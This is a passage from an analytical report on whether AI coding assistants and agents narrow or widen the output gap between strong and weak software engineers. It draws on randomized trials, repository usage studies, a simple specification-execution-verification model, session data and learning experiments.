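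None of the trials reported what happened to the absolute gap in output between junior and senior developers, but Walsh's figures allow a rough calculation. At the midpoints of the ranges, junior developers gained 33% and senior developers 10.5%, a ratio of about 3.1. Assuming each percentage is relative to the group's own earlier output, the absolute gap narrowed if senior developers started with less than 3.1 times the junior developers' output, and widened if they started with more.

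| Senior output ÷ junior output before Copilot | Ratio gap after | Absolute gap before | Absolute gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

(The absolute gaps are in multiples of the junior developer's original output.)

In timed experiments, the faster half of a group is typically twice as fast as the slower half. If Microsoft's senior and junior developers differed by about that much, Copilot probably narrowed both gaps between them. But the junior developers may already have been completing more pull requests, because senior staff spend less time coding. In that case, Copilot increased the junior developers' lead.

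The second row applies the same percentage gains to two engineers whose productivity differed tenfold, and the absolute gap between them widens. But no trial measured the gains of engineers that far apart. Microsoft's comparisons split developers at the median, so the best engineer in the company is in the same group as one slightly above the median.

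## Usage data: who gained from coding agents

The randomized trials don't show how coding agents change the gap between strong and weak engineers. Records of engineers' work cover far more people and newer tools, but selection effects can bias the results because engineers choose whether to use a tool.

### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues tried to remove such selection effects by matching each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the year before.

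The researchers first had to work out when each developer started using a coding agent. For GitHub Copilot's interactive agent, they used Microsoft's internal records. Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they searched public projects for that file and noted when each developer first committed a change to it. For Codex, they looked for the recognizable prefix it puts on the branches it creates.

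A match had to be a developer who had not visibly adopted any of the tools and was active at the same time of year. For example, if a developer made 33 commits in 11 weeks and then started using Claude Code on July 10, 2025, her match would be someone who opened a pull request on July 10, 2024, after making about 33 commits in 11 weeks. Demirer and colleagues then compared how far each developer rose above their own earlier average.

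The matched developers came from a year earlier because many developers in 2025 were using AI without leaving any trace in public code. A match from the same year might have been one of them, which would have hidden some of the effect.

Matching can't remove every difference. People often try a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work, and the extra work can look like an effect of the tool. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, made 14% more commits 21 to 30 weeks later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who adopted Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more. Those who adopted interactive agents made 109% more, so timing can explain only a small part of the average gain.

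Timing could matter more for the least active developers. When Demirer and colleagues measured the change in the number of commits instead of averaging each developer's percentage change, the rise after adopting Docker disappeared. This suggests that less active developers accounted for most of the rise. If only the least active quarter of developers had changed, their average rise would have been about 93%.

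### Large differences in percentages, smaller ones in commits

Interactive agents raised output by the largest percentage among developers who had been least active. The first three columns of figures below come from Demirer and colleagues' results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The last column gives a range calculated from a separate set of their estimates.

| Quartile of earlier activity | Commits a week before | Average individual gain | Gain × average output | Extra commits a week, better estimate |
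|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 | 0.8–2.8 |
| Second | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |
| Third | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Most active | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 | 2.4–4.5 |

Subtracting 93 percentage points from the least active quartile's gain to allow for timing still leaves 124%, twice the most active quartile's gain. Matching should also cancel out any recovery from a few quiet weeks, as random assignment did in Microsoft's trial.

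Multiplying each percentage by the quartile's average output converts it into commits. On this calculation, the least active developers gain 0.9 commits a week and the most active gain 12.8. The ratio between the two groups' output falls from about 52 to 26, while the absolute gap grows from 20.3 to 32.3 commits a week.

The data support the fall in the ratio gap, but not most of the growth in the absolute gap. The 62% figure is an average of each person's percentage change, so it overstates the most active quartile's extra commits if the less active people in that quartile had larger percentage gains.

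Demirer and colleagues also split developers into ten groups by activity and estimated the change in the number of commits directly. Output rose by 1,285% in the least active tenth, 25% in the ninth group and only 12% in the most active tenth. The most active quartile consists of the top two groups and half of the eighth, whose output rose by 36%. The quartile's output must therefore have risen by between about 12% (2.4 commits a week per person) and about 22% (4.5 commits). The lower figure assumes that the top tenth made nearly all of the quartile's commits, and the higher one that everyone in the quartile was equally active. The other ranges in the table were calculated the same way.

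These figures imply that the ratio between the most and least active quartiles fell from 52 to between 7 and 21, while the absolute gap ended up between 2% smaller and 18% larger. Developers in the middle half gained one to two commits a week, regardless of how many they made before. A tool that adds roughly the same amount to everyone's output reduces the ratios between people but leaves the absolute differences about the same.

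The average change across all developers also supports the lower figures. The simple multiplication implies an average gain of 4.7 commits a week, but Demirer and colleagues directly estimated gains of 4.1 for Claude Code, 1.6 for commits that Codex users made themselves and 1.2 for Copilot's interactive agent. However, they capped the most extreme changes before estimating the results for the ten groups. Output varies most among the most active developers, so the cap may have hidden some very large gains in that group.

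Gains from the other two generations of tools followed a similar pattern. Autocomplete raised commits by 85% in the least active quartile, 26% in the next and 21% in each of the top two, so it barely changed the ratios of commits among the more active three quarters of developers. Gains differed most between quartiles with autonomous agents, whose commits equaled 105% of developers' earlier output in the least active quartile and 7% in the most active.

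The least active quartile can include excellent engineers who work mainly on private code, so these results do not show that AI helps less skilled engineers most. An agent may make it worthwhile for such engineers to return to a neglected side project. Commits also overstate the gain in finished software, because the increase in releases is smaller than the increase in code written.

### More AI use among newcomers, but no measurable gain

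Daniotti and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%, with no significant benefit for early-career developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers. Johannes Wachs, one of the researchers, told Corvinus University that the gap is widening.

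Daniotti and colleagues had no records of who used which tool, so for their preprint they trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code. They started with Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that they knew people had written, many of them in 2018, before AI tools could write usable code. For each one, a language model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Given one function of each kind, the classifier would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

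A classifier that makes mistakes will misstate the share of AI code unless you correct for them. If it flags a share $t$ of AI-written functions and a share $f$ of human-written ones, and it flags a share $d$ of some developer's functions, the estimated share that AI wrote is

$$\frac{d - f}{t - f}.$$

If a detector flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones, and it flags 34% of a developer's functions, AI probably wrote $(34 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 30\%$ of that developer's functions.

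Daniotti and colleagues then checked whether the same developer made more commits in quarters when AI wrote more of their functions. This comparison removes lasting differences between developers, including those in skill, but not changes over time, such as a developer starting a project that involves both more coding and more AI. The researchers acknowledge that their method is not ideal for identifying causes.

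The study measures experience by years on GitHub. If more experienced developers already produced more than newcomers, the findings imply that AI widened the gap in output, both as a ratio and in absolute terms, though probably by only a few percent.

Beginners may still have gained, because a method like this one could easily miss it. It estimates the effect using only people whose AI use changes. A student who opened an account in 2023 and used AI from the first week has no earlier quarters for comparison.

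### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation for the disagreement, the age of the tools, is not sufficient. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, before interactive agents spread. But Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers gained the most even from autocomplete in 2022, a year that Daniotti and colleagues also studied.

The different definitions of a strong developer explain more. Demirer and colleagues included only developers who had made a commit at least 11 weeks before adopting a tool. They also looked for Claude Code users only in projects belonging to accounts active since before 2020. Most of their least active developers were therefore not new to GitHub, and many would count as experienced in Daniotti and colleagues' data.

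Researchers can reach different but correct conclusions about who gains from AI, depending on how they group developers. For example, if AI doubles the output of long-standing developers who rarely commit code, adds a fifth to that of long-standing developers who commit often, and does nothing for newcomers, researchers who sort established accounts by activity will find that AI reduces the ratio of frequent to infrequent committers' output, while those who sort all accounts by age will find that only experienced developers benefit.

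The way Daniotti and colleagues detected AI may also have exaggerated experts' gains. If AI drafts 40% of an expert's functions and she rewrites half of those so thoroughly that the classifier labels them as human-written, her measured AI use is 20%. Each percentage point of AI use then appears to raise her output by twice as much as it really does. The estimate for a beginner who accepts the AI's code unchanged isn't inflated in this way. Nobody has tested how much this affects the results.

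Daniotti and colleagues added 1 to each count of commits before taking logarithms, which makes gains from a low starting point look smaller. But this couldn't have completely hidden a large gain, because a developer who went from 5 commits a quarter to 10 would still show a gain of 83%.

The definitions don't explain why the two estimates differ so much. A 3.6% gain when AI writes 29% of the code implies a gain of about 13% when AI writes 100%, if the relationship in the preprint holds that far. Demirer and colleagues estimated 36% for autocomplete alone. Errors in measuring AI use probably make the 3.6% too low, since Daniotti and colleagues got larger effects when they averaged over more functions. Bursts of activity around adoption may make the 36% too high.

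Daniotti and colleagues' result also conflicts with Microsoft's randomized trial, in which newer hires and junior staff gained most from Copilot. The most likely explanation is that the two groups of newcomers differed. Microsoft's new hires had passed its interviews and worked with experienced reviewers, and some had probably programmed for years elsewhere. A new GitHub account may belong to a student on an introductory course. AI could help a competent programmer who is new to a company much more than someone still learning to program.

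No study described here has measured how much coding agents help true beginners. Daniotti and colleagues' data are too old to cover coding agents, and Demirer and colleagues' sample includes too few beginners.

### Heavy users who were already ahead

Comparisons between heavy AI users and non-users show much larger gaps. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) analyzed 2,172 developer-weeks (each is one person's work for one week) from commercial teams between September and December 2025. Harding, who runs GitClear, took AI usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and measured output partly with GitClear's own score for lasting, substantive code changes.

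Developers who didn't use AI averaged 4.3 commits a week, regular AI users 22.5 and the heaviest users 61. On GitClear's score, regular users produced 4.2 times as much durable code as non-users. Harding puts the overall difference between AI users and non-users at 4 to 10 times, but he attributes most of it to other causes.

His best evidence is a comparison of developers with their own earlier output. On a combined measure of commits and durable code, regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users but only about 25% more than they themselves had produced in the same week of 2024. If non-users' output hadn't changed since then, regular users were already producing about 3.4 times as much as non-users in 2024, so about three quarters of the gap already existed.

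Even the 25% could overstate or understate what AI added. Harding grouped developers by their weekly AI use, and he notes that people use AI more when they are busy. Comparing a week of heavy AI use with the same calendar week a year earlier therefore compares a week that was probably busy with one that could have been a vacation, which would make the gain look too large. But some of these developers were probably already using AI in 2024, which would make it look too small.

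Harding suggests two further reasons why heavy users produce more. They may be more senior, and they may be more likely to work at startups, where the median developer pushes 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. His evidence about seniority is weak, because he infers it partly from the heavy users' high number of commits, which is the difference he is trying to explain.

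He concludes that AI amplifies the habits of developers who were already highly productive. The data fit that view but don't establish it, because showing amplification would require comparing the gains of strong and weak developers who used AI equally heavily, and he did not sort developers by their earlier output. Some of the extra work may also have been of little use. Regular users rewrote or deleted 9.4 times as many lines soon after writing them as non-users did, a much larger gap than the one in output.

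The analytics company DX found a similar contrast between comparisons of users and trends over time. In DX's *AI assisted engineering Q1 impact report*, people who used AI every day merged the most pull requests, with a median of 2.4 a week. Yet in a longitudinal study, DX found that merged pull requests rose by only 10% to 15% between November 2024 and February 2026. The remaining non-users' output had recently risen too. DX suggests that AI's benefits may be spreading to them from colleagues, but the rise could also have causes unrelated to AI.

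### Cursor's 46-fold gap

Cursor has reported an even larger difference. Its top 1% of users produce 46 times as many AI-generated lines a day as the median active user, according to QOSHE's *AI Coding Power Users Are Churning Out 46X More Code Than The Rest* (May 2026). Cursor calls this the "power user gap" and lists it among the main themes of its spring 2026 report on developers' habits.

The figure measures how unequally people use AI. Nobody had any AI-generated lines before they had an AI tool, so there is no earlier gap to compare it with. An engineer who writes excellent code by hand counts as a weak user, and someone who generates thousands of lines and throws them away may be in the top 1%.

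A gap this large also existed without AI. Weekly commits in Kolassa and colleagues' open-source data from 2008 fitted a lognormal distribution with a $\sigma$ of about 1.62, which puts the 99th percentile at $e^{2.326 \times 1.62} \approx 43$ times the median. Weekly commits and daily AI-generated lines are different measures, but you would expect a 46-fold difference between the top 1% and the median wherever people differ widely in role, hours and commitment.

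The gap is smaller for measures closer to finished work. The website traeai's summary of Cursor's report gives the same 46-fold difference in AI-generated lines but a 15-fold difference in merged pull requests. The pull request figure compares different people at one time, so it can't separate the effect of AI from what heavy users would have produced anyway.

The gap also depends on which users you compare. Gergely's *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* reports, using Cursor's figures, that the median user generated about 700 lines a week and a user at the 90th percentile generated close to 9,000, about 13 times as many.

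Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the units of text that AI models process. In the most engaged group, 86.6% had started a new agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. The heaviest users also did a larger share of their work in the languages Rust, Go and TypeScript.

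Running several agents at once could help some engineers get far more done than others, since they no longer have to wait for one task to finish before starting the next. But it could equally be that engineers with more work to delegate tend to run more agents. To distinguish these explanations, Cursor would need to show how much each group shipped before it had agents, or give parallel agents to a randomly chosen group.

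### Who accepts an agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied Cursor's agent using data on developers' work experience. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, organizations merged 39% more pull requests after they got the agent. Developers' acceptance rate for the agent's code was 6% higher for each additional standard deviation of experience. If experience follows a bell curve, a developer one standard deviation above average is more experienced than about 84% of their peers.

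Experienced developers also gave the agent different instructions. For each additional standard deviation of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan before asking for code and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Developers who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

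These results suggest that experienced developers get more usable code from the same agent, which favors the view that AI amplifies expertise. However, the differences are small, and a higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean a larger gain in output. A senior developer might accept 60% of an agent's code and save an hour, while a junior accepts 55% and finishes a task that would otherwise have taken all week. Experienced developers may also accept more code because they are confident they can fix it later.

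The 39% increase applies to whole organizations, so the extra pull requests could have come entirely from senior developers or entirely from junior ones. LeadDev quotes Sarkar as saying that agents may shift work from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents". If so, typing speed should matter less to a developer's output, but the figures described here don't show which developers benefit most from that change.

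### Effects on the two gaps

The table shows what each dataset implies about the gap between strong and weak engineers. Harding's figures are based on the assumption that non-users' output did not change, and the entries for Daniotti and colleagues are based on the assumption that experienced developers already produced more.

| Study | Tool and dates | Meaning of "strong" | Ratio gap | Absolute gap |
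|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, from 2022 | More commits before adoption | Narrowed by about a third | Unclear |
| Demirer and colleagues | Interactive agents, 2025 to early 2026 | More commits before adoption | Narrowed by more than half | Between 2% smaller and 18% larger |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI-written Python, to the end of 2024 | More years on GitHub | Widened slightly | Widened slightly |
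| Harding | Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, late 2025 | Heavier use of AI | Widened from 3.4 to 4.2 | Widened by about a third |
| Cursor | Cursor, report from May 2026 | More AI-generated lines | No earlier gap to compare | No earlier gap to compare |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent, 2025 | More work experience | Not reported | Not reported |

The best evidence on agents is Demirer and colleagues' comparison, because they measured output before adoption and had a control group. They found that agents narrowed the ratio gap between more and less active developers but changed the absolute gap fairly little. Harding's figures show a widening gap, but he compared heavy users with non-users, so the widening partly reflects who had the tool.

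All of these datasets are old relative to the tools. Daniotti and colleagues' data end before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Harding's end about five weeks after the November 2025 release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues stopped their analysis in early February 2026, so only developers who had adopted an agent by early September 2025 had reached their 21st week of use. Even Cursor's report predates Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which Cursor included in its November 2026 ranking of models.

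Newer models have probably increased the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on its first adopters' commits declined and leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5. The first Copilot users in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues did not report which developers accounted for the later increase, so the gap could have narrowed further or begun to widen.

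## Which skills an agent supplies and which it rewards

A coding agent can narrow or widen the productivity gap between two engineers, depending on which parts of their work it takes over and how well each engineer does the rest. A simple model with three factors can produce both results.

### Specification, execution and verification

Suppose an engineer's weekly output is

$$\text{output} = S \times E \times V.$$

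Execution, $E$, is the number of changes the engineer makes in a week. Specification, $S$, is the share of those changes that address the right problem in a sensible way. Verification, $V$, is the share of well-specified changes that work properly after the engineer has checked and corrected them. If an invoice shows the wrong tax, specification includes finding out that the rate depends on where the customer lives, execution is writing the new calculation, and verification includes noticing that refunds now come out wrong. As in Shockley's model of scientific output, being bad at one factor reduces the value of being good at the others.

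The figures below are invented.

| | $S$ | $E$ | $V$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engineer, no AI | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Weak engineer, no AI | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.44 |
| Strong engineer with an agent | 0.9 | 30 | 0.9 | 24.3 |
| Weak engineer with an agent | 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| Weak engineer with an agent, checking poorly | 0.6 | 30 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Without AI, the strong engineer is 1.5 times as good at specification, 2.5 times as fast and 1.5 times as good at verification, and so produces about 5.6 times as much useful output (1.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). An agent that lets both engineers make 30 changes a week removes the difference in speed, and the ratio falls to 2.25. But the gap between their outputs doubles, from 6.7 to 13.5 useful changes a week, because the strong engineer turns 81% of the extra changes into useful output and the weak engineer only 36%.

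The last row shows what happens if the weak engineer can't keep up with checking 30 changes a week instead of 4. The ratio rises to 6.75, higher than before AI, even though the weak engineer still produces 2.5 times as much as before. With these numbers, the ratio gap ends up wider than it started whenever the weak engineer's verification falls below 0.24, but the agent reduces the weak engineer's output only if it falls below 0.08. (The product can't be negative, so the model leaves out the time colleagues lose to the 26 changes a week that are no use.)

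Most of the usage studies rely on commit counts, which measure little besides execution. By that measure, each of the three engineers would produce 30 changes a week with agents.

The agent also makes the other two skills more valuable. Raising the weak engineer's specification from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.24 useful changes a week without AI and 1.8 with the agent. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) make a related argument with a formal economic model in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They assume that tools for thinking substitute for skill at implementation, and find that the kind of judgment that always becomes more valuable as a result is the ability to recognize an opportunity to start or improve something.

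### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

The best evidence on how people and agents divide the work is Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The agent therefore mostly supplied execution, though it also made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

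Anthropic's five-point expertise rating partly reflects how precisely users directed Claude and what they asked it to check, so it overlaps heavily with the skills of specification and verification.

Experts got more work out of each prompt. A typical prompt in a novice session led to about 5 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 600 words of output. A typical prompt in an expert session led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference arose because experts did different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of task, its estimated value and several other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to 41% and 63% over all four.

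This suggests agents don't fully equalize execution. If the strong engineer in the example got 41% more changes out of the agent than the weak one, the ratio between their outputs would fall only to 3.2, not to 2.25. But novices can make up some of the difference by sending more prompts, and output with more words isn't necessarily more valuable.

Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the AI model classified the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. On a looser standard that included partial success, the rates were 77% for novice sessions and 91% to 92% for the rest.

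The rate of verified success nearly doubled from novice to intermediate, but rose by less than a fifth from intermediate to expert. Agents therefore seem to reward a working knowledge of the problem much more than mastery of it, so a very good engineer has only a small advantage over a competent one.

The novices' disadvantage was larger when something went wrong. Sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, still ended in verified success 4% of the time for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts' troubled sessions also involved tasks worth about twice as much on average, so the novices were probably stuck on easier problems.

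A background in software mattered less than understanding the task. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may just be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they want, which counts as evidence of success.

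An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link between them. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and a session with passing tests is more likely to count as a verified success. The data are also observational, and although Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, people who know a subject may still choose tasks that the agent is likely to get right. Anthropic excluded automated use, in which software sends the prompts, although this is a substantial share of activity. The company also sells Claude Code, so it benefits from the finding that people in every occupation can succeed with it.

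The study has no sessions without an agent, so it can't show whether the gap between novices and experts was larger or smaller before agents. For people who can't program, it must have been much larger. A lawyer with no coding experience would almost never have finished a working script by hand, but with an agent such people come within a few points of software engineers.

In a randomized experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 54 computer science students took a quiz on web programming and then built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. With the chatbot, students who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games. With the agent, nearly everyone did well, so quiz scores made no measurable difference, though they might have on a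 harder task. With either tool, students with higher quiz scores understood their own code better. The agent made up for a lack of skill in writing the program but not in understanding it, as you would expect if agents supply execution and reward verification.

### Checking code that AI wrote

An agent widens the ratio gap in the example only if the weak engineer is much worse at checking the agent's code than at checking code written by hand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured something close to this. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third task without attempting it. The researchers then planted bugs in both pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants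 to find them.

| | Written by hand | Written with a chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |

The chatbot reduced average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but participants didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. They ran their tests about as often with the chatbot as without it, and ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

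Even so, participants were only about a tenth worse at finding bugs in code they had written with the chatbot than in their own code. If the weak engineer's verification fell by a tenth, to 0.54, and the strong engineer's didn't fall, the ratio between their outputs would still narrow from 5.6 to 2.5. Code from an autonomous agent is more like the code participants had never seen, where they found about a quarter fewer bugs than in their own. A fall of that size would give a ratio of 3. Both falls are much smaller than the drop from 0.6 to 0.2 that widened the gap. But participants checked three short pieces of code, one at a time, and knew there were bugs to find. An engineer with 30 changes to check in a week, most of which look fine, may do much worse.

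Participants who rated themselves as better programmers found bugs faster, by about 37% for each point on a five-point scale. But among participants with similar self-ratings, each extra year of professional experience went with about 5% more time per bug, which is another reason not to treat seniority as a measure of skill.

People may also check their work differently when they use an agent. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) recorded developers' brain activity, screens and prompts in one session with GitHub Copilot's chat and another with Cursor's agent. With the chat, participants asked for explanations of the code and read the changes themselves. With the agent, they described what the app should do and judged the result by looking at the running app. They also came to trust AI more, although their mental load was no lower. Looking at the running app is a good way to find a misplaced button,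 but it may not reveal that the app sometimes shows one customer another customer's data.

Agents do some of the checking themselves. Goedecke reports that an agent will often object if you deliberately try to make an obvious mistake, such as storing different users' data in a way that mixes it up. It still misses subtle errors, especially those that depend on other parts of the codebase. In terms of the model, the agent sets a minimum level of verification, which helps only engineers who would otherwise have verified less. Goedecke's claim that AI raises the floor for weak engineers depends on this checking as well as on faster coding.

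Developers in general show little sign of becoming careless after they adopt agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Testing improved slightly and coding effort stayed about the same. The largest change was in pull request descriptions, which became 77% longer. This is weak evidence of extra care, since an agent can write a long description in seconds. These results are averages, so they could hide a decline among the weakest developers.

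### Learning with an AI assistant

Engineers have traditionally learned to find faults by writing code, getting it wrong and fixing it. If an agent does all of that for them, they may be slower to develop the skill they need to supervise it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 52 developers, most of whom had at least four years of coding experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

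The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin put it at 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The group with AI was about two minutes faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Scores were lower with AI at every level of coding experience, and the largest difference was on questions about debugging. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing those errors.

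The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the participants who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
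| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people who worked without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged 33%. But the groups were very small. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may already have been better at learning new libraries.

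Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because an agent needs less involvement from the user than a chat assistant does. Their trial can't test that, and a quiz taken straight after the task may be a poor guide to what people learn over months of work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh (2026) found that programming students with ChatGPT scored higher on the coding tasks than those without it (89% compared with 69%), but remembered less both immediately (41% compared with 53%) and after 48 hours.

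Small differences in learning could matter a great deal over several years. Suppose three engineers start with the weak engineer's 0.6 for specification and verification. The first codes by hand and makes 4 changes a week. The second leaves everything to an agent and makes 30. The third uses an agent but takes time to understand its code and makes 25, a slowdown roughly equal to the one Shen and Tamkin's more engaged participants accepted. The first and third improve by 0.05 a year on both skills, and the second doesn't improve.

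| Weekly output | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, learning | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| With an agent, not learning | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| With an agent, learning | 9.0 | 12.3 | 16.0 |

The engineer who doesn't learn produces the most in the first year, so a manager who looks only at this year's output will encourage the wrong habit. By the fifth year, a strong engineer who makes 30 changes a week with an agent produces 2.25 times as much as the second engineer but only 1.5 times as much as the third. Coding by hand produces the least in every year. Losing some learning is therefore a poor reason to avoid agents altogether, at least for an employer who cares about output.

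Goedecke thinks an engineer who simply passes on an AI model's work is "almost certainly learning less" than one who makes bad decisions independently. But he suggests in a footnote that weak engineers may be an exception, because if a model's code is consistently better than your own, reading it could be a good way to learn, as long as you pay attention to where it is better.

This is plausible, since people often learn from better programmers. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two participants who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it got the highest scores, though two people are too few to show much. The difficult part is paying attention. Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's edits without reviewing them understood their code less well than those who approved each file separately. The students who reviewed least also tended to score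 lower on the first quiz, so the engineers who could learn the most from an agent's code may be less likely to read it.

Learning less about one task doesn't necessarily make someone a worse engineer. Goedecke, in *Software engineering may no longer be a lifetime career*, compares AI with the move from assembly language to C, which made programmers less effective in some ways and more effective in others. Some developers say they learn more with AI because they attempt more. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% described doing work they couldn't have done before, and developers reported learning new skills in the process. These are self-reports, and nobody tested what the developers had learned.

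### When agents plan and check as well

The three-factor model assumes that engineers still do most of the specification and verification. If agents become good at both, the gap could almost disappear. Suppose an agent's judgment guarantees everyone a score of at least 0.8 on each. With 30 changes a week, the weak engineer then produces 19.2 successful changes and the strong one 24.3. The ratio falls to 1.3 and the difference to 5.1, a smaller difference than before AI. If the agent guarantees 0.95, both produce about 27, and neither adds anything to what the agent could do alone.

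Goedecke says some engineers are already close to that point, pasting colleagues' messages into Claude Code and pasting back its replies. He says no strong engineers work this way, because even a lazy one will catch obvious errors.

Autonomy could also widen the gap, because an engineer who no longer has to watch one agent can direct several. If the strong engineer can run four agents and the weak one only one, their outputs become 97.2 and 19.2, and the ratio is back to about 5. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model in which people take problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. In the model, the least knowledgeable gain most from AI that can only give advice, because it helps them with those problems. The most knowledgeable gain more from AI that can work by itself, because it does routine work for them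 instead of competing with them as an adviser.

How many agents one person can run depends largely on how much checking their work needs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly while the cost of verifying the result is rising, because feedback on long tasks is slow and few experts can judge the work. It predicts that companies will respond by using a lot of unchecked work. If they do, an engineer's skill at verification would have less effect on how much the company ships and more on how much of it works.

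Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents are doing more of the work but can't yet replace all of the engineer's judgment. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, perhaps partly because agents made fewer mistakes or fixed more of them unprompted. In October 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* still described AI as able to supply skill faster than it could reliably judge its own work.

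Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise becomes less valuable over time, which would mean that the models had begun to supply the judgment users now bring. Its data on occupations don't show this. Success rates rose for everyone over the seven months, but the five-point gap in coding sessions between people in software jobs and other users stayed the same.

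## Code review and the cost of weak engineers' AI-written work

When an engineer can't check an agent's work, someone else has to, and on most teams that is a reviewer. Whether AI makes weak engineers less harmful therefore depends largely on how it changes the time their reviewers spend.

### Two predictions about the same pull request

Goedecke expects reviewers to lose less time to weak engineers' code. He says these engineers' worst pull requests, which once could never have worked, are now ordinary AI pull requests, "wrong in some ways, baffling in others" but functional line by line. He compares dealing with such a colleague to using Claude through a slow chat window. Replies may take hours or days, and you can't see how the agent reached its answer, but he much prefers that to treating the colleague as an "unwitting saboteur".

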